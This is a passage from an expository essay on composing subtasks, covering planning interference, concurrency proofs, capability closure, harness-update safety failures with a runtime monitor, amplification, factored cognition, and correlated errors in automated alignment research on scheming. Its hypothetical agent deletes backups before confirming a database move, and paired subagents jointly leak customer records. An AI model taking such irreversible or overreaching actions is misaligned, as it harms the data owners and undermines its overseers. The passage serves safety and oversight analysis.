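Tate's own program, INTERPLAN, uses the breaks to work out a new order. When both orders fail, it takes the condition that caused the last break (here, that A is clear) and achieves that condition before the goal it had broken. This gives the three-step plan. Tate still thought the linear assumption was a very powerful heuristic, and wanted planners to drop it only where it had failed.

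STRIPS could recover because a block that has moved can move back. Tate mentions a problem that does not allow this kind of recovery, swapping the numbers in two computer registers. Copying the first number into the second register achieves half of the goal but erases the number needed for the other half. Starting with the opposite copy erases the other number, and repeating steps cannot restore the lost number in either case. The agent has to save one number somewhere else first, a step that neither subplan contains. Similarly, an agent that deletes a company's backups and then corrupts its database cannot restore the data by repeating steps.

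### Being able to do each but not both

Sometimes no reordering or extra step would make the subplans work together, because the agent has to choose between them. Coalition Logic, a logic of what groups can bring about, uses ⟨C⟩φ to mean that group C has a joint action that makes φ true whatever everyone else does. Such abilities don't always combine. In the simplest counterexample in *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026), one agent has two actions. Action *a* leads to a state where only p is true, and *b* leads to one where only q is true. The agent can ensure p and can ensure q, but neither action ensures p ∧ q.

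Like Ky φ, the formula requires a single thing that works in every case. Here that thing is an action, and an action that works for p may not work for q.

Separate groups do better. If C and D have no members in common, then

⟨C⟩φ ∧ ⟨D⟩ψ → ⟨C ∪ D⟩(φ ∧ ψ).

In the proof, C takes the action that ensures φ and D takes the action that ensures ψ. Each action works whatever the others do, so together they ensure both φ and ψ.

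The rule applies to subtasks given to separate subagents only if each subagent can guarantee its result whatever the others do, which is a demanding condition. A subagent that moves the database cannot guarantee that the data will stay recoverable, because another subagent may delete the backups. It can guarantee only that, if the backups are kept, the data will stay recoverable. Most reviews of subtasks result in conditional guarantees like this one, which the rule cannot combine. The rule also covers only a single round of simultaneous actions and, as Liu and Wang noted, does not hold for plans with several steps.

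### Steps that need only each other

A combined plan can also reach its goal while including steps that nobody should have taken. Researchers in AI planning call a step justified if the plan needs it, which is a different sense from a justification as a reason to believe something. Fink and Yang (1993), in *A Spectrum of Plan Justifications*, distinguish several grades, listed here from weakest to strongest:

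| Grade | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Backward justification | Every step brings about some condition that the goal or another such step uses. |
| Well-justification | Dropping any single step would spoil the plan. |
| Greedy justification | Dropping any step, along with every later step that then becomes impossible, would spoil the plan. |
| Perfect justification | Dropping any group of steps would spoil the plan. |

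Pouring hot water into a cup and then microwaving it passes only the first test. Microwaving counts as bringing about part of the goal because it is the last step that makes the water hot, even though the water was already hot.

A stranger case is this plan for heating a cup of water:

1. Fill the cup.
2. Empty the cup.
3. Fill the cup again.
4. Put the cup in the microwave.

The plan is well-justified. Without step 2, step 3 would be impossible, because the cup would be full. Without step 3, an empty cup would go into the microwave. Yet steps 2 and 3 can be removed together. The greedy justification check detects this. It removes step 2, then step 3, which has become impossible, and finds that the remaining plan still works.

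An agent can do the same thing. For example, it might make a temporary copy of some customer records early in a task and delete the copy at the end, without using it in between. An overseer checks each step by asking whether the plan could do without it. If the agent skips the deletion, a stray copy is left behind. If it skips the copying, the deletion fails because there is nothing to delete. Both steps therefore look necessary, but together they only expose the records for a while.

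Finding every such group is hard. Fink and Yang report that reducing a plan to a perfectly justified one is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all plans. Even a 20-step plan has more than a million groups of steps that could be dropped. More limited checks are much faster. *ACPBench* (2024), a test of how well language models reason about plans, includes questions on whether a plan can do without a single action or a pair of consecutive ones, which a program can work out quickly. That check would catch the problem in the cup example, but not the one in the customer records example if the copying and the deletion were many steps apart. The greedy test would catch both. Later researchers reinvented it under the name "action elimination", according to *Improving Plan Execution Flexibility using Block-Substitution* (2024).

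### Presuming that subplans do not collide

People often split goals and merge the resulting plans, usually without trouble. In *Reasoning Defeasibly about Plans* (1998), the philosopher John Pollock offers an account of why this is reasonable. Someone who merges two plans infers defeasibly that the result is good, meaning that the inference is reasonable unless a specific reason against it turns up. The planner should look for such reasons. One is destructive interference, in which some step of the merged plan makes a subgoal false before the plan has used it.

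Pollock argues that an agent in a complicated environment can't do better than this. If the agent has to work out the effects of an action by reasoning, a thorough search will eventually find any interference that exists. But if there is none, the search may never end. The agent can't conclude at any point that it has looked far enough, so it would never carry out any plan if it insisted on certainty.

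The argument depends on how the agent learns what its actions do. Standard planners have a complete table of effects, so they can finish checking whether the parts of a plan interfere with each other. The storage plan is close to this case, because anyone can list what deleting a backup does. An agent that runs unfamiliar code on somebody else's servers has no such table. An overseer who approves that agent's plan because every part looks good is making Pollock's inference, which is reasonable if somebody has looked for interference. Pollock's account doesn't settle how long to look, but it makes sense to look longer before a step that the agent cannot undo.

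### Checking proofs against each other

Computer scientists met the same problem when parts of a program began to run at the same time on shared data. Their basic tool is the Hoare triple, {P} *c* {Q}, which means that if P is true before the command *c* runs, and *c* finishes, then Q is true afterwards. Triples combine easily when one command follows another:

from {P} *c*₁ {R} and {R} *c*₂ {Q}, infer {P} *c*₁; *c*₂ {Q}.

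The condition R that the second command needs must hold when the first command finishes. If the storage agent deletes the backups first, the move's requirement that the backups exist no longer holds, so the two proofs cannot be combined.

For commands that run in parallel, written *c*₁ ∥ *c*₂, there is a tempting rule:

from {P₁} *c*₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} *c*₂ {Q₂}, infer {P₁ ∧ P₂} *c*₁ ∥ *c*₂ {Q₁ ∧ Q₂}.

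Running two commands together may not produce the results that each produces alone. Lecture slides from the Australian National University give an example in which a variable *x* starts at 0. One command adds 1 to *x* and the other adds 2. Alone, the first would give *x* = 1 and the second would give *x* = 2. Running both gives *x* = 3, whereas combining the separate results would require *x* to equal both 1 and 2.

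Owicki and Gries (1976), in *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I*, keep the rule but add a condition called interference freedom. Each proof states an assertion before and after every step. For every assertion R in one proof and every step *a* in another, one then has to show that

{R ∧ pre(*a*)} *a* {R},

where pre(*a*) is the assertion just before *a*. In words, no step of one part may make false anything that another part's proof relies on.

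The proofs that start from *x* = 0 fail this test, since adding 2 makes "*x* is 0" false. The slides use weaker assertions, which pass:

| Command | Assertion before | Assertion after |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | *x* is 0 or 2 | *x* is 1 or 3 |
| Add 2 | *x* is 0 or 1 | *x* is 2 or 3 |

One of the four checks is that "*x* is 1 or 3" must still be true after the other command runs. That command adds 2 only when *x* is 0 or 1, so if both assertions are true, *x* is 1 and becomes 3. The other three checks work the same way. At the end, *x* is 1 or 3 and also 2 or 3, so it is 3.

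Each of these assertions allows for what the other command may already have done, so whoever wrote the first proof had to know something about the second command. Owicki and Gries's method lets people prove the parts one at a time, but each proof has to take the other parts into account.

Weaker assertions are not always enough. Notes from the University of Bremen discuss a variable *y* that starts at 0 and two parallel commands that each add 1. No assertions about *y* alone can prove that it ends up as 2. Each command's first assertion has to allow *y* = 0, so its last assertion has to allow *y* = 1. Both last assertions are then true when *y* is 1, so together they can't prove that *y* is 2. The usual remedy is to add a variable, needed only for the proof, that records whether each command has run.

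With *n* parts that have *k* steps each, and *k* + 1 assertions in each proof, the number of checks is

*n*(*n* − 1) × *k*(*k* + 1),

which comes to 2,700 for ten subtasks of five steps. That is a lot for a person but little for a computer. It is also enough to compare one step with one assertion at a time, even if three or more parts interact. Each check has to cover every state that the two assertions allow, whichever other parts helped to produce that state. Passing all the checks doesn't show that the program will ever finish, and Owicki and Gries give separate methods for that.

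### The storage plan again

In the storage plan, let *b* be "the backups exist" and *d* be "the main database is intact". The deletion relies on *d*, and the move relies on *b* for as long as it lasts. Two of the checks are:

- {*b* ∧ *d*} delete the backups {*b*}, which fails because the deletion makes *b* false.
- {*d* ∧ *b*} move the database {*d*}, which fails because a move can corrupt what it moves.

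The first failure rules out deleting the backups before or during the move. The second is easier to overlook. Even if the agent moves the database first, a bad move removes the reason for deleting the backups, and deleting them anyway destroys the last good copy.

What is missing is a record, like the extra variable in the Bremen example. Let *v* be "the agent has finished the move and confirmed that the new host holds the whole database". The deletion now waits for *v* and relies on it instead of *d*. The move relies on "*b* or *v*", since it needs the backups only until the confirmation. The new checks are:

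- {(*b* ∨ *v*) ∧ *v*} delete the backups {*b* ∨ *v*}. This holds, because the deletion leaves *v* true.
- {*v* ∧ ¬*v*} any step of the move {*v*}. This holds trivially. The steps of the move all come before the confirmation, so the assertion before each of them includes ¬*v*, and no state satisfies both.

The possible schedules then compare as follows:

| Schedule | Outcome of the check |
|---|---|
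| Delete, then move | Fails, because the backups are gone when the move starts |
| Delete and move at once | Fails, because the backups may disappear during the move |
| Move, then delete | Fails, because the move may have damaged the database |
| Move, confirm, then delete only if the confirmation succeeds | Passes |

The last schedule works only if its confirmation is reliable. If the agent only counts the files on the new host, it may record *v* when some of them are damaged. The check also has to start again whenever a subtask is added to the plan. For example, a third subtask that clears unused files off the new host could make *v* false, although its reviewer might see no connection with backups.

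### Promises instead of steps

To apply Owicki and Gries's rule, someone has to see every step of every part. A main agent that receives only short summaries from its subagents is not in that position. Assume–guarantee reasoning, which computer scientists including Cliff Jones developed from the early 1980s, works with promises instead. Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for "if everything around M keeps to A, then M keeps to G". The simplest rule is:

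from ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩, infer ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G⟩.

The word "true" means that no assumption is needed. For the storage plan, let M₁ be the subagent that moves the database and M₂ the one that deletes the backups. The assumption A is that nobody except M₁ touches the database, and that nobody deletes a backup before the confirmation. The guarantee G is that the company has a complete copy of its data at every moment. M₁ can ensure G if A holds, and M₂ can ensure A unconditionally by waiting for *v*. A reviewer can check each subagent's promise without reading the other's steps. Somebody still has to think of A and ask M₂ to promise it, which nobody did in the original plan.

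It is tempting to let two parts rely on each other:

from ⟨G₂⟩ M₁ ⟨G₁⟩ and ⟨G₁⟩ M₂ ⟨G₂⟩, infer ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨G₁ ∧ G₂⟩.

This rule is not valid in general. Suppose two reviewers each approve a change either after reading it or because the other approves it. If the second reviewer approves only changes that somebody has read, so does the first, and vice versa, so both premises of the rule are true. But the two reviewers can approve a change at the same moment, each relying on the other, even though neither has read it.

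The fix is to let each reviewer rely only on *earlier* approvals. The first reviewer to approve a change then has no approval to rely on and must have read the change. More generally, suppose that each part keeps its promise at any moment if the other has kept its promise at every earlier moment. Then neither part can be the first to break its promise, so both promises always hold. This reasoning works for promises that something bad will never happen, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. For example, if each of two subagents promises to send its results once the other's arrive, both can wait forever without sending anything or breaking their promises.

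### Harmless apart and harmful together

Interference takes away something a subtask needs, but combining subtasks can also give an agent something it should not have. In another of Wang's examples, two agents each choose *a* or *b*, and p comes true only if both choose *a*. The two agents can ensure p together, but neither can alone. So even if a reviewer establishes that neither of two subagents can leak a customer list alone, the two may still be able to leak it together.

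Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, builds a theory of AI agents around this point. The theory describes a system by its capabilities, such as searching for flights or querying a database, and by rules under which some capabilities jointly produce others. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything the agent can reach from A by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing on a given list of forbidden capabilities.

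Spera proves that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe. The counterexample has three capabilities and one rule, by which *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce the forbidden capability *f*. For instance, *u*₁ could be reading customer records, *u*₂ sending email outside the company, and *f* sending customer records outside the company. Then

cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, but cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}.

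The failure requires a rule with at least two inputs. If every capability depended on just one other, anything reachable from the union of the two sets would be reachable from one of them alone.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have long known how combined permissions can give someone more access than intended. The more practical contribution is a way to check whether a group of agents is safe. A set of capabilities is minimally unsafe if it is unsafe but becomes safe when any one capability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include a minimally unsafe set. A company could list these sets in advance and check every new team of subagents against the list, although the list can become very long.

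Spera examined 900 records of agents using tools, taken from two public benchmarks, to find out how common such dependencies are. In 42.6% of the records (47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench), at least one capability required two or more others together. Most of these dependencies are probably harmless, as in Spera's travel example, where an itinerary requires both a flight booking and a hotel booking. The figure measures how often such dependencies occur, not how often they are dangerous, and Spera does not present it as evidence of any actual incident. An automatic rule found the dependencies in ToolBench. Two people who labelled a sample of the records largely agreed with each other, but the planned tests on two further benchmarks had not been completed.

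Another reason for caution is that Spera works for a company, Minerva CQ, and the methods are the subject of a provisional patent, so there is a commercial interest in showing that checking components separately is not enough. The central theorem is correct and easy to verify, but some of the further results are wrong. One theorem states that the gain from adding capabilities is submodular, which means that a new capability never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one. But in the three-capability example, adding *u*₂ to the empty set gains one capability, while adding it to {*u*₁} gains two. The paper's guarantee about acquiring capabilities greedily depends on that theorem. A lemma behind its map of safe acquisitions fails on the same example, because it rules out acquiring *u*₁ for an agent with no capabilities, which is in fact safe.

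The theory also assumes that an agent never loses a capability once gained. This makes closures easy to compute, but the theory cannot represent interference, such as one subtask deleting a backup that another needs.

### Updates that pass their tests separately

In a separate experiment, *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful combinations in running agents. They studied harnesses that update themselves as the agent gains experience, by adding to its memory, rewriting its prompts, or giving it new skills and tools. In their illustration, one update adds Bob to the group of people who may use the company's accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Each update is harmless alone, but together they give Bob access to the bank account.

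The researchers used existing methods to generate the updates, designed none of the updates to cause harm, and ran every agent on Qwen3-32B. They tested each pair of updates on a request in four configurations: neither update, only the first, only the second, and both. A pair was eligible only if the agent behaved safely in the first three configurations and could still do its task with either update alone. An eligible pair counted as a compositional failure if the agent did something unsafe with both updates and the record of the run showed that the combination was responsible.

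| Benchmark | Combinations tested | Eligible | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

Across the three benchmarks, there were 43 failures in which both updates had passed separately. Zhang and colleagues also tested groups of three updates, counting only groups in which each update alone and every pair had been safe. They found 15 failures among 138 eligible groups on AgentDojo and 3 among 578 on Agent Security Bench.

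These rates are weak evidence of how often deployed agents fail, which the researchers did not set out to estimate. Agent-SafetyBench supplied only 11 eligible pairs. The 600 combinations on AgentDojo all used variants of one request, a refund calculation, and shared a single new tool, so problems with that tool could account for many of the failures. The experiment does establish that such failures happen without an attacker and that testing every pair can miss some of them.

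That last result is consistent with Owicki and Gries's method. Comparing one step with one assertion at a time is enough there because the checks cover every state the assertions allow, whereas a test covers only the states that occur in that run. Nobody can yet write reliable assertions about how a remembered fact and a reworded prompt will affect a language model. The non-interference check is therefore more useful for the things an agent acts on, such as databases and permissions, than for the model's own behaviour.

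The number of combinations to test grows quickly as updates accumulate. With three kinds of component and *n* versions of each, there are 3*n*² + *n*³ combinations across components, which is 1,300 for ten versions and 9,200 for twenty. Instead of testing them all, Zhang and colleagues keep a map of groups of updates that seem likely to interact. When every update in a group becomes active in the same run, a monitor checks the agent's next action before it takes effect.

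On AgentDojo, the monitor reduced the 22 failures to 2 while checking about a third of the agent's actions. Checking every action left 1 failure but added 104 seconds to each task, compared with 33 for the monitor. An existing method that re-tests the whole harness after each update left 6 failures, because even a test of the whole harness covers only the interactions that arise during it. The monitor had an advantage that an ordinary overseer would lack, because it judged actions by the same safety criterion that the benchmark used to score them. It would probably catch fewer failures in an agent whose dangers nobody had defined beforehand.

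## Amplification and factored cognition

Owicki and Gries's checks require someone to write down what every step relies on. Nobody can do that for a task like designing a city's transport network, and one person may not be able to tell a good design from a bad one. In 2018, several researchers proposed splitting such tasks repeatedly until a person could handle each piece, then combining the results. People would use the combined result to train or judge an AI system, so the system could learn an error in the combination.

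### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a way to train a model on questions that no person can answer alone. They call it iterated amplification. Let H be a human expert and X the model. One round goes as follows:

1. The system draws a question Q from a chosen collection.
2. H asks a subquestion that would help with Q, and a copy of X answers it. H then asks another, which may depend on the first answer, and so on up to a fixed number.
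3. H reads the subanswers and gives an answer A to the original question.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give directly the answer that H needed help to reach.

The next round begins with a slightly better X. At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help. Once X has learned those, H can answer somewhat harder questions by splitting them into parts that X can handle, and X then learns to answer these directly too. If all goes well, X eventually answers roughly as an enormous team of copies of H would. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a person answers a question with access to a model M. The method repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

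H's time is expensive, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to imitate the way H splits questions and combines answers. H′ produces the examples that X learns from, while H keeps supplying examples for H′.

H makes the combination claim in step 3 by treating A as the right answer given the subanswers. Nobody checks this claim, and there may be nothing to check it against. Suppose H compares two designs for a transport network. Copies of X can estimate the costs, usefulness and risks of each, but H decides how much cost should count against usefulness. H's way of combining the answers therefore partly defines what a good answer is.

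Christiano and colleagues also discard the tree of subquestions after training, and the finished model X may solve the problem in a completely different way. An overseer who asks X a question gets A without the subanswers or H's reasons for combining them. The training process may be a good reason to believe A, but it doesn't explain why A is true.

In an example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), part of the combination claim becomes a subtask. A person splits the defence of a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. The third subtask exists because the person thought of it. Nobody asked about interactions in the storage plan, where one subagent looked at the database and another at the backups. A network with ten kinds of component has 45 pairs and 120 groups of three,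 and the person would have to guess which of them deserve a question.

### Five tasks with known rules

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles whose right answers a computer can work out, using a hand-written algorithm in place of H.

| Task | What the model has to find | Times the splitting algorithm was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after many identical shuffles | 7,000 |
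| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label that belongs to a connected group of points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

For comparison, models trained directly on the right answers needed tens of millions of examples. Models trained by amplification learned the same tasks without those answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice as much computation per question.

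The rule for the shuffling task is

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)),

where σᵏ(*x*) is the position of item *x* after *k* shuffles. To find an item after four shuffles, H asks where it is after two, and then asks where an item starting from there would be after two more. The combination claim is a mathematical identity that holds for every shuffle, so two right subanswers guarantee a right answer.

In the shortest-path task, to work out the distance from *x* to *y*, H asks for the first point *z* on the way, asks for the distance *d* from *z* to *y*, and answers *d* + 1. This is correct only if *z* lies on a shortest path. H checks that *z* is next to *x*, and returns a question mark if it isn't, but a point next to *x* can still be the start of a detour. Another part of the algorithm compares two candidates for *z* and keeps the one closer to *y*, which lets training weed out detours.

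Even with good rules, accuracy fell slightly with each added level, because an answer at one level depends on several correct answers from the level below. The experiments show that a model can learn from a sound method of combining answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can find such a method for interesting questions about the real world.

### Workers who see only a piece

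*Factored Cognition* describes an attempt by Ought, a research non-profit, to find out whether people can solve hard problems by combining small contributions from workers "who don't know the big picture". For example, a person might have 15 minutes to answer a question and be able to delegate parts of it to 100 assistants. The assistants are equally capable, have 15 minutes each, and work so fast that their answers seem to arrive at once. If each assistant also had 100 assistants, the 10,101 people involved would put in more than 2,500 hours of work, but nobody would think about the problem for more than 15 minutes.

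Every worker who splits a question makes a combination claim when answering it. The worker who asked the question sees the answer but usually not how it was reached. Checking the claim would take another subquestion, and someone would have to decide it was worth asking.

Ought also ran trials with people. In one, programmers took turns working on mathematical puzzles like those on Project Euler, a website of problems solved by writing short programs. Each player had about ten minutes before someone else took over from the notes. One player later recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the notes took up the whole turn. The best turns began with a specific job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime, which a player could finish without understanding the rest of the problem. But an earlier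 player must have understood enough of the problem to see that the solution needed such a test. These puzzles also have a single right answer, so people can check the finished program as a whole, which is often impossible for the tasks that factored cognition is meant to make manageable.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes other trials in which people judged structured arguments for claims about film reviews, again piece by piece.

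Researchers soon put language models in the workers' place. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a model from 2020, work out expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either directly or one step at a time. A harder version used functions defined in terms of other functions, so that each question branched into several. The accuracies were:

| Depth | Expressions, direct | Expressions, in steps | Branching functions, direct | Branching functions, split |
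|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.40% | 66.35% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
| 2 | 4.40% | 39.45% | 0.6% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 1.60% | 17.20% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly because one wrong step can spoil an answer. The scores for branching functions may be too low, because the published sample prompt has mistakes in the examples that teach GPT-3 to combine subanswers. One example gives *f*(5) as 5 and then calculates with the correct value, 44. On mathematical word problems, where it is less obvious what the steps should be, GPT-3 scored close to the 20% expected from guessing, with or without worked steps. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so the pattern in these results matters more than the exact scores.

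### Making the combination claim a statement of its own

In one formal version of factored cognition, an explanation of a statement *s* is a list

(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ, *s*ₙ₊₁),

where *s*ₙ₊₁ is the statement "*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ together imply *s*". Without this last statement, the list doesn't count as an explanation. A worker can receive *s*ₙ₊₁ as a question like any other, and can split it further.

For the storage plan, *s* could be "the company could have restored its data at every moment". An explanation might then be:

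- *s*₁: Usable backups existed when the work began.
- *s*₂: Nobody deleted a backup until the agent had confirmed the new copy of the database.
- *s*₃: *s*₁ and *s*₂ together imply *s*.

One worker can confirm *s*₁ by testing the backups, and another can confirm *s*₂ from the log. The worker who gets *s*₃ has to think about what could go wrong even if both statements are true, which requires neither the backups nor the log. They might notice that something could damage the new copy after the confirmation, in which case *s*₃ is false and the list needs another premise.

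This premise links the subtasks to the goal. It is the one missing in the logic of knowing why, where separate reasons for *s*₁ and *s*₂ don't explain that link. The formal version of factored cognition therefore requires a claim that people reviewing subtasks can easily forget.

But the definition requires only that *s*₃ be true, and a worker can verify that without knowing why it is true. Verifying the whole list therefore shows that *s* is true, but not always why. By this definition, even the argument from a flagpole's shadow to its height counts as an explanation, although it is only a justification.

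Splitting *s*ₙ₊₁ doesn't get rid of the combination claim either, because each split produces a new statement that the new parts imply the old one. Suppose we start with *s*, move to the implication statement in its explanation, then to the implication statement in the explanation of that one, and so on. In any finite tree, we eventually reach an implication statement that nobody has split, so somebody has to accept at least one combination claim directly.

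That is acceptable if the claim is easy. The formal version also gives every statement a difficulty, meaning how hard it is for a particular person to verify. A bad split can leave all the difficulty in the implication. For example, anyone can "explain" a hard theorem with the premise "2 + 2 = 4" and the claim that this implies the theorem, but verifying that claim is as hard as verifying the theorem. A split helps only if the parts and the implication are all easier to verify than the original statement. This is true for the shuffling task, but it's hard to say whether it is for the transport network.

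Workers also have to work out how to split the problem. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is easy to split for someone who knows that the first step is to show how to get a new prime from any finite list of primes, but someone who doesn't know the proof may never think to ask for that step. So an easy explanation may exist that none of the workers find. In debate, which the next section covers, a model that is supposed to already know the answer chooses the split.

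### Assistants who help to judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, a related method that splits the judging of a task. In ordinary reward modelling, a user gives feedback on an agent's results, another model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains to earn high predicted ratings. This assumes that judging a result is easier than producing it. When judging becomes too hard, the user gets help from agents that have learned narrower tasks in the same way. The first agent, A₁, learns from the user alone. A₁ then helps the user judge A₂, A₂ helps the user judge A₃, and so on.

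Suppose the user wants an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading every draft would take too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop, and assess the flow of the prose. The user makes the combination claim by turning these assessments into one rating.

The list of aspects has to be exhaustive, because the new agent is free to develop any aspect that nobody judges in any direction, including a bad one. The proposed remedy is to have one agent suggest how to divide the evaluation and another look for aspects it leaves out. The user could also judge the division by what happens later in the real world. Both would be checks on the combination claim, but a list that covers every aspect can still miss how they fit together. A novel may have a good plot and convincing characters who would never have set that plot in motion. An assistant that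 looks for omissions would need to add whether the plot and the characters suit each other as a separate aspect.

| Method | Who makes the combination claim | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated amplification | The person H, or the model H′ that imitates H | Nobody, unless H asks a subquestion about it |
| Factored cognition | Every worker who answers a question from subanswers | A worker who receives the claim as a separate question, as the formal version allows |
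| Recursive reward modelling | The user, who turns several assessments into one rating | Possibly an agent that looks for missing aspects, or the user after seeing real-world results |

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* leaves open whether errors accumulate from one agent to the next. A simple calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that each agent adds errors of its own in 1% of cases and inherits a fraction *c* of the previous agent's error rate, so that

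*e*ₖ = 1% + *c* × *e*ₖ₋₁.

If *c* is one half and the first agent's error rate is 1%, the rate never exceeds 2%, however long the chain gets. If *c* is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising. Real errors won't follow such a neat formula, but the user needs some reason to think each round of judging catches more of the old errors than it passes on.

### Summaries of summaries

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested recursive splitting on novels. They trained versions of GPT-3 that could read only 2,048 tokens at a time (a token is a word or part of one), while the books in their training set averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed algorithm cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarised every section, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book, which usually took three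 rounds of combining. The model also saw as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two that the model had written. They judged each summary only against the text it summarised, which at the higher levels was a set of other summaries. This saved time because reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these smaller jobs.

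For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020 that the model had never seen. Two people read and summarized each book, then rated the model's summaries and each other's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than summaries for any individual subtask. The researchers were not surprised, since errors from every level end up in the final summary.

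In one case, the model misread a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the main character's hand. The model had only that passage and wrote that the request was for "her hand in marriage", but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it was for a dance. A reviewer who saw only the same passage might well have approved the model's reading.

A whole-book summary can also go wrong without a bad decision at any level, because a main theme of the book may not stand out in any one chapter. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which small details gradually build up a picture of love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so a good summary leaves it out, and the person combining the chapter summaries can't see the theme. If every summary contains only what its source supports, the final summary will be accurate, but it will still omit that theme.

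The model's summaries also often read more like a list of events than a coherent account. In a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, a version trained only on sample summaries introduced someone called Laura, who has breast cancer, between a remark about brutal politics and one about American policy in the Middle East. The summary doesn't explain who she is or why she is mentioned.

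Training on the full tree did no better than training on the first few sections and the summary that combined them, although more training at the top level should in theory have made the summaries more coherent. The last version of the largest model got worse, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Reviewers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. Because the quality of these summaries declined towards the top of the tree, human judgement was probably least reliable there, where combining the parts mattered most.

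Wu and colleagues would have liked reviewers to judge every summary against the book, using the lower-level summaries as aids and going back to the original when something seemed confusing. They decided against it because the models could read so little at once and because it would have complicated the work. Many current models can read a whole novel at once, which removes the first obstacle for novels, but there will always be larger tasks.

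### Whether every task comes apart

Wu and colleagues regard the question of which tasks people can usefully split as open. In principle, workers who follow simple instructions and pass notes can carry out any computation, because each of them can perform one step of a program. If such a group fails, nobody came up with the right program. But finding that program may take long, uninterrupted thought. A student who reaches a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook has usually solved dozens of easier ones and developed a feel for the subject. A chain of workers with 15 minutes each would have to put all of that into writing.

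*Task decomposition for scalable oversight*, a summary of a session from a 2023 course on AI safety, lists further objections:

- Some tasks are serial, so that later steps have to wait for earlier ones.
- In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess against a large group of amateurs with help from strong players, and won.
- The older model GPT-2 would probably not beat GPT-3 even if it worked through every problem in steps.

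Christiano and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing out that copies of X can work one after another. They add that the group doesn't have to be efficient, because its answers are still useful for training if ten copies together do 10% better than one. By that standard, the amateurs only needed to play better together than one of them would alone. Kasparov's win is a problem for the more ambitious hope that enough ordinary workers could match any expert at anything. The comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-3 is also relevant to that hope.

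The course summary's reply is that splitting can help people verify an answer even if it can't produce one. This seems right when a flaw is in one place, like a wrong step in a calculation. It is less convincing for a theme spread over twenty chapters, because a reviewer who reads them one at a time will miss the same things as the writer.

Christiano and colleagues also note that X doesn't have to work in pieces after training, and may learn to treat a problem as a whole. That could make X faster and perhaps more reliable. But X learns to imitate answers combined from pieces, so if splitting loses a theme in every training example, training won't teach X to restore it.

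The subagent systems in tools like Claude Code and Codex split tasks and combine results in much the same way, usually without training on the combined answer. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, splitting in the right places helped with everyday tasks but not with hard command-line tasks.

### Errors that go the same way

In amplification, copies of one model answer all the subquestions. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage over human teams because copies have no office politics or conflicting interests. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues see a danger in relying on copies in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026).

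Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan to have AI agents do the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. Somebody then has to combine many studies into one estimate of the probability that the new system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate can be badly wrong even if every study is correct up to its stated uncertainty. Suppose ten studies suggest that the system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is false, all ten may be misleading.

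The effect can be large. Say that each study would miss a scheming system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001,

or about one in ten million. If there is also a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten studies miss the system whenever it is, the chance is at least 5%. No review of a single study would reveal the difference, because it lies in how the studies relate to one another.

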